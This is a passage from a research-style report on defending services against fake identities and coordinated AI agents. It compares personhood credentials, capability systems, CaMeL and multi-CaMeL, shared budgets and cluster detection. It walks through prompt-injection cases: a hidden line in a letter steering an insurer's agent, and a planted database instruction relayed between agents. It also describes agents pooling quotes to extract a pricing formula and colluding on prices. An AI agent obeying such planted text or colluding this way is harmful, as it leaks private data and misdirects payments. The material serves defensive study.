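Suppose the server costs $1 an hour to rent. To make each identity cost an attacker even $0.20, the puzzle has to keep the server busy for 12 minutes. The old phone would need 200 hours, or more than eight days, to solve the same puzzle and open one honest account. Puzzles that run better on phones than on servers would narrow the gap, but an agent's operator already pays for computing power and may hardly notice the extra cost.

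### Weaknesses of each limit

None of these limits holds up against every likely problem:

| Problem | Personhood credential | Anonymous token | Deposit | Puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting or selling | Holders can sell access | Clients can sell unused tokens | Owners can sell accounts with deposits already paid | Attackers can hire others to solve puzzles |
| Theft | A thief can enroll wherever the owner hasn't | A thief gets the remaining tokens | A thief may collect the refund | Malware can use victims' computers |
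| Excluded people | Those without documents or a nearby enrollment site | Those who fail the issuer's test | Those who can't spare the money | Those with old devices |
| Issuer errors | Some people enroll twice, and others can't enroll | One party gets too many tokens | Honest people lose deposits | No issuer |
| Biometric privacy | At risk if the issuer uses biometrics | At risk only if the issuer requires biometrics | Not affected | Not affected |
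| Wealthy attackers | Can pay many holders | Can buy many accounts or devices | Can fund many deposits | Can rent fast servers |
| Honest users with thousands of agents | Need a higher limit | Need more tokens | Tie up $50,000 per 1,000 agents | Pay for more computing |

Resale is a known problem for World. In 2023, Gizmodo relayed a report that people in China were buying iris data from people in Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere for as little as $30. The company replied that sellers were passing on verified World IDs, not iris scans. Selling IDs is just as bad for a service that relies on the limit. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* reports that the company had detected several hundred cases of fraud. The problem may have continued. EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project* describes a more recent accusation by a cryptocurrency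 investigator that World had created a black market in verified accounts.

Even a $30 credential is a much stronger barrier than an American phone verification at $0.26. An attacker would pay $30,000 for 1,000 credentials to collect $20,000 in credits. But the attacker can reuse the credentials at other shops, so if two shops make the same offer, the attacker collects $40,000 and makes a profit. The separate codes that protect customers' privacy would also keep the shops from noticing that the same 1,000 credentials were used at both.

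Adler and colleagues reply that a limit makes people reluctant to sell, because they would be giving up their only credential from that issuer. This argument is persuasive about people who need the credential every day, but less so about people who use none of the services that require it and for whom $30 is a lot of money.

Privacy also makes theft harder to fix, because an issuer that never recorded which key belongs to whom can't easily cancel a stolen one. Backup codes can help, but if replacement is too easy, people can falsely claim to have lost a credential to get a second one. World's April 2026 update added account recovery and key replacement, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. Those features should help honest users who lose a phone, but they wouldn't identify someone who willingly handed over an account.

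### Mistakes, privacy and exclusion

Checking that an applicant has not already enrolled gets harder as a system grows, because the issuer has to compare each applicant with everyone enrolled. If a scanner wrongly matches two different people's irises once in a billion comparisons, a system with 18 million people enrolled would wrongly turn away about 1.8% of new applicants. With a billion enrolled, it would turn away about 63%. The issuer could require a closer match before rejecting anyone, but then more people would enroll twice.

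A dishonest issuer is a bigger danger than a faulty scanner. Adler and colleagues warn that an issuer could create fraudulent credentials for its own use, and suggest outside audits. An auditor might notice more credentials than eligible people, but a government could probably hide 10,000 invented citizens among 50 million real ones. A service that expects state-backed attackers should consider this risk when choosing its issuers.

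A person can replace a stolen password but not an iris. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* quotes World as saying that the Orb turns its images into a code to check for earlier enrollments, then sends the encrypted images to the user's phone and deletes its own copies. Users have to trust that each device does this. World has published the Orb's designs, which helps, but Adler and colleagues say that doesn't fully settle whether the hardware is sound.

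Consent is also questionable when a company pays people in cryptocurrency to be scanned. Privacy Guides notes that World's users are mostly in Latin America, Africa and Asia, often in places with weaker legal protections. It fears that if enough people enroll, others will have little choice but to do the same.

Adler and colleagues expect similar pressure on agents. Owners of trustworthy agents have a reason to verify them, so services may come to assume that unverified agents are untrustworthy. That would help services screen out fraud, but it would also penalize people who can't get a credential. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and a hostile government could deny credentials to its critics. One of the best arguments for biometric systems is that they can reach people without documents, but only those who live near a scanner and accept the risk.

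### Organizations with thousands of agents

The insurer's hundred assistants would exceed a limit of five agents per person. The insurer could ask 20 employees to vouch for five each, but five agents would lose their standing if the employee who vouched for them left, and a ban for one agent's mistake could affect that employee's private life. The insurer should have its own credential, with a limit suited to its size. Issuers would then have to check that companies are real and separate, since one person can own many shell companies.

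Exa's approach avoids some of this difficulty because it limits only what Exa gives away. A company can run as many agents as it likes if it pays for their searches. This works less well for votes, reviews and tickets, where the service wants to prevent people from paying for more.

### When every agent has a different owner

Adler and colleagues argue that personhood credentials reduce deception because one verified dating profile does much less damage than hundreds of profiles, and a ban is harder to evade. They don't claim that the credentials eliminate deception. A person can still hand their one profile to an agent and use it for a scam. Their argument is a strong case for limits as protection against Sybil attacks.

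The protection from a per-person limit doesn't extend to agents that really do belong to different people. Suppose 1,000 policyholders each have one agent, and each agent asks the insurer for one quote. If the agents pool the answers, they could work out much of the insurer's confidential pricing formula. Every agent would have a genuine owner and a different code, and each owner's count would be one. The owners wouldn't have to know about it. The agents in OpenAI's package store began sharing notes without anyone telling them to. A popular agent product could have millions of distinct, verified owners.

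## Can access depend on the action instead of the actor?

When the insurer's reader agent followed a hidden instruction in a letter, the database correctly identified the agent making the request. It could have checked the action instead, by verifying that the request carried a right to read that particular claim and that the choice of claim came from the employee rather than the letter. A system that checks these things can refuse a bad request from a correctly identified agent and allow a good request without knowing who sent it.

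### Access lists and capabilities

Most systems give each file an access list of the users who may open it, and the operating system checks that list for the current user. In a capability system, each program instead holds a list of capabilities, which are unforgeable rights to particular resources. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, in a design for computers that ran many users' programs at once. A program could use a block of memory only through an entry in its list, and the entry specified whether the program could read, change or run that block.

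A table with a row for each program and a column for each file can record the permissions in either an access-list system or a capability system, so the two can look equivalent. Miller, Yee and Shapiro argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that such a table leaves out how programs use their permissions. With an access list, a program supplies a file's name, and the system separately checks whether the program may open that file. With a capability, the program names the file and presents the right to use it in a single step.

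Capabilities prevent the confused deputy problem. At Tymshare, a user named the billing file as the place for a compiler's debugging output, and the compiler used its own authority to open it. Tymshare first added a command that let the compiler choose between its own authority and the user's, but some programs needed more than two authorities. *The Confused Deputy* describes a version in which the compiler holds a capability for its statistics file and the user gives it another for the debugging output. A user who can't write to the billing file doesn't have a capability for it, and so can't give one to the compiler.

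Capabilities don't stop every such attack. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that an attacker can sometimes influence which resource a program uses without giving it a capability. For example, a letter could steer an agent with rights to 200 claims toward the wrong one. They also showed that tracking where data came from can prevent these attacks with fewer restrictions on programs than capabilities alone would need.

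### How CaMeL works

An AI agent chooses its actions based on the text it reads, so one remedy is to keep text an attacker could have written away from the model that chooses them. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting the work between two models. A quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text, and a privileged model plans and calls tools without ever reading that text.

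Google DeepMind's CaMeL (short for Capabilities for Machine Learning), from 2025, adds a way to track data and check each action. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts. If the employee asked it to answer complaint 5512 about claim 30466, it would work like this:

1. The privileged model receives the employee's request and descriptions of the tools, but not the letter. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
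2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the letter and the claim as variables, without showing their contents to the privileged model.
3. When the program needs something from the letter, the quarantined model extracts it and returns a value, such as the customer's question.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags.
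5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, its inputs and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

The program might look like this:

```
letter   = read_letter(5512)
question = quarantined("What is the customer asking?", letter)
claim    = read_claim(30466)
reply    = quarantined("Answer the question.", question, claim)
send_mail(to=address_on_file(30466), body=reply)
```

The hidden line is a request for claim 20817, but no step in the program reads that claim, and nothing in the letter can add one. Under this property, called control-flow integrity, only trusted information, such as the user's request, determines which sequences of tool calls are possible.

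The letter can still affect the values in the program. Suppose the employee had asked for a reply to the address in the letter. The quarantined model might return the attacker's address, and the program would then try to email details of the claim to the attacker. The tags guard against this because the reply inherits the claim's list of permitted readers, which doesn't include the attacker, so the policy denies the email. The tags wouldn't stop a hidden line in the letter from adding the promise of a refund to the reply, because that reply would go to a permitted reader.

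### Results and costs for one agent

The usual test is AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, with malicious instructions planted in the data that agents read. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL on all 97 tasks. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 tasks when there was no attack. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59, but some attacks on it succeeded.

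CaMeL's policies account for much of its loss. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with and without its policies, and compared it with their own agent, RANDORI. The table gives their results with GPT-5.2.

| System | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks in completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
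| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| RANDORI | 75% | 2 of 432 |

With so few tasks, the difference between RANDORI and CaMeL without policies could be chance. The drop when CaMeL's policies are on is more convincing, because a second model also fell to 37.5%, from 70.8%.

Planning before reading untrusted data stops many attacks without any policy. In 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack, the attack required an action that a plan for the task would not normally include. But one task was to follow the instructions in a file exactly. CaMeL's privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the file's contents could determine which tools ran. With policies off, one attack on each of the two models succeeded this way.

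RANDORI completes more tasks partly because its planner can decide in advance to trust certain outside data. Three of the banking tasks require this because the agent must read a file and act on its contents. Both successful attacks on RANDORI exploited one of these tasks, where the attacker replaced a bill that the agent had to read from a file and pay. A tag can show that the bill came from the file, but not whether the bill is genuine.

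Garby and colleagues also found errors in CaMeL's tracking. In one case, inserting an untrusted value into text made the value count as trusted. RANDORI has a stronger foundation because a computer has checked proofs that its underlying language tracks data correctly.

CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that on the median AgentDojo task, CaMeL processed 2.82 times as much input text as an undefended agent and generated 2.73 times as much output. In tests in *ToolFence* (2026), CaMeL was significantly slower than defenses that only filter text or adjust prompts.

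Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT avoids some wasted work by checking a program before it runs. Suppose the insurer requires approval before any payment. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when the program reached the payment, perhaps after the program had read dozens of letters. CaMeLoT maps the program's possible paths and, if any path reaches a payment without approval, sends the program back to the privileged model for repair. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT can reject some safe programs.

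Agents that click around a screen are harder to protect. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes branches in advance for whatever might appear, such as a cookie banner. Its programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five on AgentDojo, and the system kept at most 57% of leading models' performance. An attacker could still disguise an advertisement as a cookie banner and get the agent to click it. A policy can't easily prevent this, because what a click does depends on what is on the screen.

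### When CaMeL agents work together

All these results are for single agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that a group of agents isn't safe even if every member runs CaMeL.

Researchers asked a lead agent to send a summary of job applicants' details to Julie on Slack. One sub-agent could read the database, and another could send messages. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address. The database agent and the lead agent both kept to their original programs, but the lead agent put the summary, with the planted instruction in it, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's privileged model treats any request from the lead agent as trusted, so it treated the untrusted text as trusted too and added the email to its own program.

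Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that nearly all such hierarchies have this weakness. If even one tool returns untrusted data, at least one possible user request would let that data change an agent's plan. The proof assumes that agents can include tool results in their requests to one another, which is the main reason to use a team of agents.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction and its content. The instruction might be "Send the provided content to the recipient," while the content is passed separately as a variable that the receiving agent's privileged model can't read. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and variables keep their tags when they pass between agents.

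To test multi-CaMeL, the researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of sub-agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no defense, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. GPT-4.1 was the most vulnerable, with 36.1% of attacks succeeding when it had no defense. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so this test gives little evidence of how much multi-CaMeL would help the newest models against stronger attacks.

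On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL on each agent cut the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL cut it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, CaMeL cut it by 13.4 points and multi-CaMeL by a further 0.85. Protecting the group therefore lowers the success rate much less than running CaMeL on each agent does.

These tests covered only teams with a lead agent, and the researchers turned CaMeL's policies off. The tests didn't cover agents that share a folder, deal with one another as equals or have different owners. In principle, tags could stop the insurer's agents from matching names to diagnoses, because the combined report would inherit tags from both sources and a policy could block it. If the agents had different owners, the insurer would also have to trust the garage's interpreter to keep the tags accurate, so it would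 need to know whose interpreter it was.

### A $10,000 budget for 50 agents

Some limits work regardless of what an agent intends or has read. Suppose the insurer gives 50 agents a total of $10,000 for emergency repairs after a storm. It could write the limit in several ways:

| Rule | Most the 50 agents can spend |
|---|---|
| Each agent may spend $10,000 | $500,000 |
| No single payment may exceed $500 | No limit, because agents can make more payments |
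| Each agent may spend $200 | $10,000, but no agent can pay a $600 bill |
| All agents draw on one $10,000 balance | $10,000 |

For the shared balance to work, the agents must have no direct access to the bank account. Each holds only a capability to request payments from a budget service:

1. An agent requests $600 for a named payee and gives the payment a unique number, so that repeating the request after a lost connection won't pay twice.
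2. The service checks that the balance covers the payment and subtracts $600. It does both in one indivisible step.
3. The service pays the bill. It restores the $600 only if the bank confirms that the payment failed.

If the service checked the balance and deducted the payment in separate steps, all 50 agents could check at the same moment, see $10,000, and spend $600 each, for a total of $30,000. Because the service does both in one indivisible step, it approves 16 payments, leaving $400, and refuses the 17th. An agent gains nothing by splitting $600 into six payments of $100, or by starting sub-agents, because every payment comes out of the same balance.

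The cap limits the loss but doesn't prevent fraud. One misled agent could still send all $10,000 to a thief. An additional limit of $1,000 per agent would reduce that loss to $1,000, but ten misled agents could still empty the account. The cap also fails if any agent has another way to pay, such as a company credit card.

A shared cap can limit reading as well as spending. A daily cap on the insurer's total quotes could protect its pricing formula from the thousand policyholders' agents that pool their quotes. But once the cap was reached, honest customers couldn't get quotes either.

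### Approvals, delays and undoing mistakes

For payments above $5,000, the insurer could require approval from any two of three parties, such as a claims manager, the policyholder and an outside repair assessor. Each approval should name the exact amount and payee. The service also has to add up payments to the same payee, or an agent could split $6,000 into 12 payments of $500 and never need approval. A thief could get around this by using 12 payee names, so the service still has to verify who the payees are. The approvers must also be separate parties, and a second approval adds little protection if the approvers tend to make the same mistakes.

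A delay gives people time to catch a mistake that every automatic check missed. If payments wait 24 hours and an employee reviews them each afternoon, the insurer can cancel a fraudulent batch before any money leaves. The delay is useless if nobody reviews the payments, and it is hard on a customer who needs money right away to fix a burst pipe. The insurer might therefore pay the first $500 immediately and hold the rest.

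Making actions reversible can reduce the need for delays. If a database keeps deleted claims for 30 days, the insurer can let an agent delete them without approval, provided the agent can't empty the archive. But the insurer can't undo the disclosure of a diagnosis, so it makes sense to put the strictest advance checks on actions like that.

### Can colluding agents share their capabilities?

In the strictest capability systems, an agent can pass a capability to another agent only if it already has a capability to contact that agent. Miller and colleagues point out that an administrator can therefore confine a group by giving it no connection to the outside. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) applies this kind of system to AI agents. The operating system's core controls a separate channel for each tool function, so malicious text can't give an agent a channel it lacks.

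Many capabilities on the internet, however, are just strings of characters, which an agent can copy into any message. Tying the string to a key helps, but an agent can still use its own capability on another's behalf and pass along the result. The shared budget still limits total spending in this case, because passing around the right to spend doesn't increase the balance. A secret is harder to protect, since one agent with access can reveal it to all the others.

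Miller and colleagues describe a way to cancel shared access. An agent gets a capability to a forwarder, which relays the agent's requests to the real resource. Switching off the forwarder cuts off that agent and everyone it shared the capability with. This avoids the problem with exchanged tokens, where canceling the planner's token might leave the researcher's token working.

### Open-ended work

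Rules about actions work best when somebody can list the acceptable actions in advance. That is easier for "answer this complaint" than for "sort out the storm claims". *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) quotes researchers who say their designs constrain agents to "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". Peters-Gill and colleagues saw the effect in their tests, where most failures happened because an agent had committed to a plan before seeing the data. An ordinary agent could add a step when a result showed it was needed, but a CaMeL agent could do so only if its program already allowed for it.

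A company could let an employee approve exceptions, but frequent exceptions would bring back approval fatigue. It could also write looser policies, which would let more attacks through. For open-ended work, the shared budget is probably more useful than a detailed plan, because the insurer can choose a tolerable loss without predicting how the agents will spend the money.

### Who gets the first capability?

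Somebody has to decide who receives a capability. If the shop issues its $20 credit as a capability, false accounts receive valid capabilities too. The shop can cap its total spending, but the false accounts could then use up the money before honest customers arrive. To set a fair limit for each person, the shop still needs some way to tell people apart.

Capabilities therefore reduce the need for identity checks but don't eliminate it. Suppose the insurer checks the garage's identity once, then gives the garage's agent a capability to bill up to $6,000 for one repair, payable only to the garage's bank account. The insurer doesn't need to identify the agent each time it sends an invoice, and someone who stole the capability could only use it to send money to the garage. But if the garage never did the repair, the insurer would need to know who owned the garage to recover the money.

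## Can risk be scored for a group instead of an account?

If the shop that gives each new customer a $20 credit can't verify who is behind each account, it can look for accounts that seem to belong together and treat them as one customer. This is the most direct fix for risk-based authentication, which scores each account separately and so would approve a thousand simultaneous logins.

### From links to limits

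Group scoring has four steps:

1. The shop builds a graph, in which each account is a point and a link joins two accounts that have something in common. They might share a device or payment card, act at the same moments, post similar text, or hold delegation tokens that name the same user.
2. It finds clusters, which are sets of accounts with many more links to one another than to everyone else.
3. It scores each cluster using facts that no single account reveals, such as how many members are new and how much they have claimed in total.
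4. It applies one limit to the whole cluster. If 500 linked accounts each ask for a $20 credit, the shop can grant one credit instead of paying out $10,000, much as a team of agents can share one budget.

If the shop normally sees 20 such logins a minute and 1,000 arrive, it should score the cluster by estimating how likely that is without anybody coordinating them. Multiplying the members' scores wouldn't work, because an individual score below 1 suggests that the account's owner is logging in. A thousand scores of 0.5 multiplied together would make the cluster look safer than any of its members.

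Links also vary in strength. A shared payment card is good evidence of a common owner, while a shared cloud provider is weak evidence. Even rare coincidences produce many false links when there are many accounts. For example, 100,000 accounts form about 5 billion pairs, so a coincidence with odds of one in a million per pair would falsely link about 5,000 pairs. A single false link can join two large, unrelated clusters.

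Services therefore combine signals. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) lists similarity, timing, copied content and network patterns among the signals now in use. Different signals can produce quite different graphs. On Moltbook, *Agents in the Wild* found 160 pairs of agents with closely matching activity times, but 301 clusters of agents with similar names.

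*Trust Without Trusting* (2026) applies the idea to a registry of agents. The registry links agents whose endorsers largely overlap, and penalizes most agents whose endorsements come from fewer than three unrelated fields. If an operator re-registers an agent under the same principal, its past violations carry over. The thresholds are rules of thumb that nobody has yet tested against determined attackers, and the three-field rule could penalize honest specialists.

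### SybilGuard and SybilRank

Early research on this problem used friendships as links. In *SybilGuard*, Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues (2006) assumed that an attacker can create any number of identities but can persuade only a limited number of honest people to trust them. Only a few links, called attack edges, would then connect the false identities to the honest part of the network, no matter how many identities the attacker creates.

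To decide whether to accept a stranger, a participant's computer traces a long route from friend to friend, and the stranger's computer does the same. The participant accepts the stranger if the routes cross. Everyone forwards routes by a fixed rule, so two routes that arrive from the same friend always leave toward the same next friend. Routes from false identities that use the same attack edge therefore merge, and the participant accepts at most as many of these identities as there are steps in a route.

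Yu and colleagues simulated a network of a million people with an average of 24 friends each. With 2,500 attack edges, an honest participant accepted another honest participant 99.8% of the time. The limit on false identities failed for 0.2% of honest participants, most of whom were friends with several attackers.

But that limit was loose. Routes were 1,906 steps long, so each attack edge could admit up to 1,906 false identities, and 2,500 edges could admit almost 4.8 million. Honest identities were guaranteed to outnumber false ones only if the network had 524 attack edges or fewer.

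Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012), in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, designed SybilRank for companies that can see their whole network. It works in three stages:

1. Staff check a few accounts in each large community, and the system divides a fixed amount of "trust" among those that pass.
2. In each round, every account divides its trust equally among its friends. The system stops after a few rounds, before the trust has spread evenly.
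3. The system divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts. Staff inspect those at the bottom.

A simplified network shows why this depends on the number of attack edges. Suppose the honest accounts list a million friends in total, the false accounts list 100,000, and trust mixes thoroughly within each side. If trust spread evenly, the false accounts would have 9.1% of it. With 100 attack edges, they have only 0.2% after 20 rounds, so they stand out. With 10,000, they have 8.2% and look almost normal.

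Cao and colleagues tried SybilRank on Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, which had about 11 million users. They estimated from samples that nearly all of the 50,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. Above the lowest 200,000, the share of fakes fell to about 50% and then 10%, because some fake accounts had befriended many real users. Of the accounts that users reported, only about 5% were fake. Cao and colleagues could not publish how many fakes SybilRank missed.

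The results may not carry over to other networks. Joining Tuenti required an invitation, so every fake account had at least one link. Cao and colleagues cite a study of the Chinese network RenRen in which 70% of the detected fakes had no links to other fakes. Later systems relied less on the assumption that fake accounts have few friends among real users. Íntegro predicts which real users are likely to befriend fakes, and Boshmaf (2016) reports that it was up to ten times as precise as SybilRank at Tuenti. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes a Facebook system that uses differences in how people respond to friend requests from real and fake users. The system performed well even on new accounts that had sent only a few requests.

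AI agents weaken the assumption further. In SybilGuard's simulation, about 100 attackers each had to win the trust of 25 people to create 2,500 attack edges. Agents can hold thousands of friendly conversations at once. Otsuka and colleagues point out that their operator needs only computing power, not the willing participants a human conspiracy requires.

### Detecting coordinated AI agents

*MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) builds a graph of 11,874 Moltbook agents from 30 days of activity. It records a coordination episode whenever enough agents act on the same new post or comment within a set number of minutes. Each episode that two agents share strengthens the link between them.

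One shared episode is weak evidence that agents are connected. If the threshold were five agents in ten minutes, a popular post that drew a comment every minute would link dozens of unrelated agents. Agents that repeatedly appear together are more suspicious, though they may just have similar interests. Over 98% of the episodes lasted less than a day, so a service that updated its clusters weekly would usually act too late.

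Posts with coordinated activity received about 506% more early interaction than similar posts without it. Part of that gap arises because a post counts as coordinated only if it gets a burst of early interaction. Mukherjee and colleagues also caution that nobody has confirmed which episodes were deliberate, so we can't tell from the data how many hostile groups a detector would catch.

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) avoided this problem by creating the hostile groups themselves. They took real messages from 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging service, and added campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 fake channels. A language model wrote ten ordinary posts a day for each fake channel as cover, plus one or four that promoted an invented story.

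Most of their detectors counted similar posts by two channels, then adjusted for how much each channel published. For example, two news channels with 400 posts each and 20 matches would have a link strength of 0.05 (20 ÷ 400), while two false channels with 50 posts each and 15 matches would have a link strength of 0.3 (15 ÷ 50). Without this adjustment, large news channels looked more suspicious than the campaign because they covered the same events.

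The table gives each detector's AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a random false channel above a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Signal | Easier campaign | Harder campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 when channels copy one message | 0.36–0.53 when each rewords it |
| Shared web links | 1.00 when posts share a link | Uninformative when they don't |
| Close timing | 0.95–0.97 when channels post within five minutes | 0.42–0.54 when posts are spread over six hours |
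| Similar wording | 0.86–0.93 for reworded stories with distinctive names | 0.74–0.80 for vague stories |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 with four campaign posts a day | 0.87–0.94 with one a day and a vague story |

Comparing meanings worked very well against busy campaigns, even when half of the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. It worked less well against the hardest quiet campaign, despite a score of 0.87. On average, only 0.3 of the ten channels ranked most suspicious were fake. To catch 80% of that campaign's channels, the detector also had to flag 16.6% of the real ones, compared with at most 0.3% for the busy campaigns.

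### When honest agents look alike

The usual search for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent is much less reliable when unrelated owners use the same AI model. If 1,000 policyholders ask the same popular assistant to find a cheaper policy, the insurer may receive 1,000 similarly worded requests from people who have never met.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis saw an extreme version of this when they replaced 100 real channels with agents that all used one model. With no campaign present, the typical simulated channel scored about 40 times higher for similarity than its real counterpart. When the researchers added false channels, the detector that compared meanings did little better than guessing, with an AUC of about 0.6. To catch 80% of the false channels, it had to flag 62 to 72 of the 120 honest ones.

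Real agents run on many different models, so the effect should be smaller in practice. The false channels in this test also published about four times as many cover posts as before, which made them harder to find. But the test shows that a detector can fail because honest accounts have become more alike, even if attackers haven't improved.

Timing has a similar weakness, because unrelated agents with the same settings could run on similar schedules. Agents that run on OpenClaw wake at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more. Li used that rhythm to identify Moltbook agents that were probably acting without human prompting.

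An attacker can give each agent a different model, schedule and writing style. Honest owners have no reason to do this, so the most uniform groups on a service may eventually be the honest ones. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that some coordination may leave no detectable trace.

### Why most flagged groups may be honest

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if hostile groups are rare. Suppose a service has 10,000 groups, of which 10 are hostile. A detector that catches 95% of hostile groups and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones will flag an average of 9.5 hostile groups and 99.9 honest ones. About 9% of the flagged groups are hostile (9.5 ÷ 109.4).

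The table compares this with other error rates. The last two rows use Antonakaki and Ioannidis's results for individual channels, so they are only a rough guide to groups.

| Detector | Hostile groups flagged | Honest groups flagged | Share of flagged groups that are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% detection, 1% false alarms | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| 95% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
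| 80% detection, 0.3% false alarms (busy campaigns) | 8 | 30 | 21% |
| 80% detection, 16.6% false alarms (hardest quiet campaign) | 8 | 1,658 | 0.5% |

As with payment approvals, a second check helps most when its errors are independent of the first check's. With the first row's error rates, an independent second check would leave about nine hostile groups and one honest group flagged. If the second check repeated half of the first check's false alarms, about 50 honest groups would remain flagged, and only 15% of the flagged groups would be hostile. So after comparing text, checking payment cards would be more useful than running another text comparison.

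### Penalties and appeals

When only 9% of flagged groups are hostile, a service shouldn't ban them all. If each group has 50 agents, the 100 false alarms would shut out 5,000 honest agents. The shop could instead give each flagged group one credit immediately and hold the rest for review. An honest customer would have to wait for a $20 credit, but an attacker with 500 accounts would get little.

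Group penalties can also punish people for their association with others. If an intruder takes over one of 200 accounts on an office network, a limit on the whole cluster also affects the other 199. In Antonakaki and Ioannidis's simulation, some honest channels repeated a campaign's story after reading it. In the runs with reworded posts, such channels accounted for 11 of the roughly 65 honest channels the detector flagged.

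False alarms were also uneven across communities. In the hardest quiet campaign, the detector that compared meanings flagged 29% of the channels that collect public reports on the conflict and 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels, but no Israeli ones. During the June 2025 war between Iran and Israel, the detector that compared wording flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%). With so few channels the percentage is imprecise, but the reversal suggests that the choice of detector can determine which community gets the most false alarms. Antonakaki and Ioannidis recommend that anyone using such detectors check the errors separately for each community.

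An attacker could frame a competitor by copying its posts or endorsing its agents, which would create links between them without the competitor's consent. Links that both sides have to accept, such as SybilGuard's friendships, are harder to abuse this way.

In a fair appeal, the service would tell the account's owner what kind of link caused the penalty and let them show that the account is separate, for instance with a personhood credential. The service could keep its exact thresholds secret, since publishing them would help attackers stay below them. If many accounts in a cluster are shown to have different owners, the service should reconsider the whole cluster instead of releasing the accounts one by one. But different owners can still coordinate, so proof of separate ownership is more useful in a dispute over a new-customer credit than in one over price-fixing.

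Tuenti's staff handled 250 to 350 reports an hour, or one every 10 to 14 seconds, which is too little time to judge whether 50 accounts belong together. If the owners of a tenth of the 5,000 wrongly flagged agents appealed and each case took 15 minutes, the service would need 125 hours of staff time.

### Who can see enough?

Suppose an operator spreads 300 accounts evenly over 30 shops, and each shop investigates only clusters of 20 or more accounts. Each shop sees only ten, so none investigates. A payment company or an AI provider might see all 300, but it may not know what the accounts are doing at each shop.

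Reid and colleagues propose population-level monitoring, in which the operator of a shared marketplace looks for patterns across all its agents. Warning signs include simultaneous price changes and bids that reinforce one another. An alert could automatically suspend the agents involved. The operator would require participating companies to share data from their own monitoring, since sellers who profit from collusion have little reason to volunteer it.

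Agents can collude without false identities or even messages to each other. Reid and colleagues cite German gas stations, where profit margins in markets with two or three sellers rose by about 36% after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms that had no direct way to communicate. But prices also move together when the cost of oil rises, so an automatic suspension based only on matching prices could shut down honest sellers.

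On the open internet, no marketplace operator sits between the agents. Reid and colleagues say that the infrastructure for monitoring them does not exist. Organizations could voluntarily monitor agents together or combine results that each calculated from its own data, but these methods are at an early stage. It is also unclear what legal protection a company would have if it triggered a halt across several platforms.

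Sharing data between platforms raises privacy problems too. Two shops can use private set intersection, a cryptographic method, to find the payment cards they have in common without exchanging full customer lists. Most matches would still belong to ordinary people who shop at both. Personhood credentials wouldn't help the shops find matches, because their codes differ from shop to shop.

The shops could share only the clusters they have already flagged, which would expose fewer customers. But one shop's mistake could then get an honest group refused at all 30. Each warning should therefore include its evidence and an expiry date, and when an appeal succeeds, the shop that issued the warning should notify every shop that received it.
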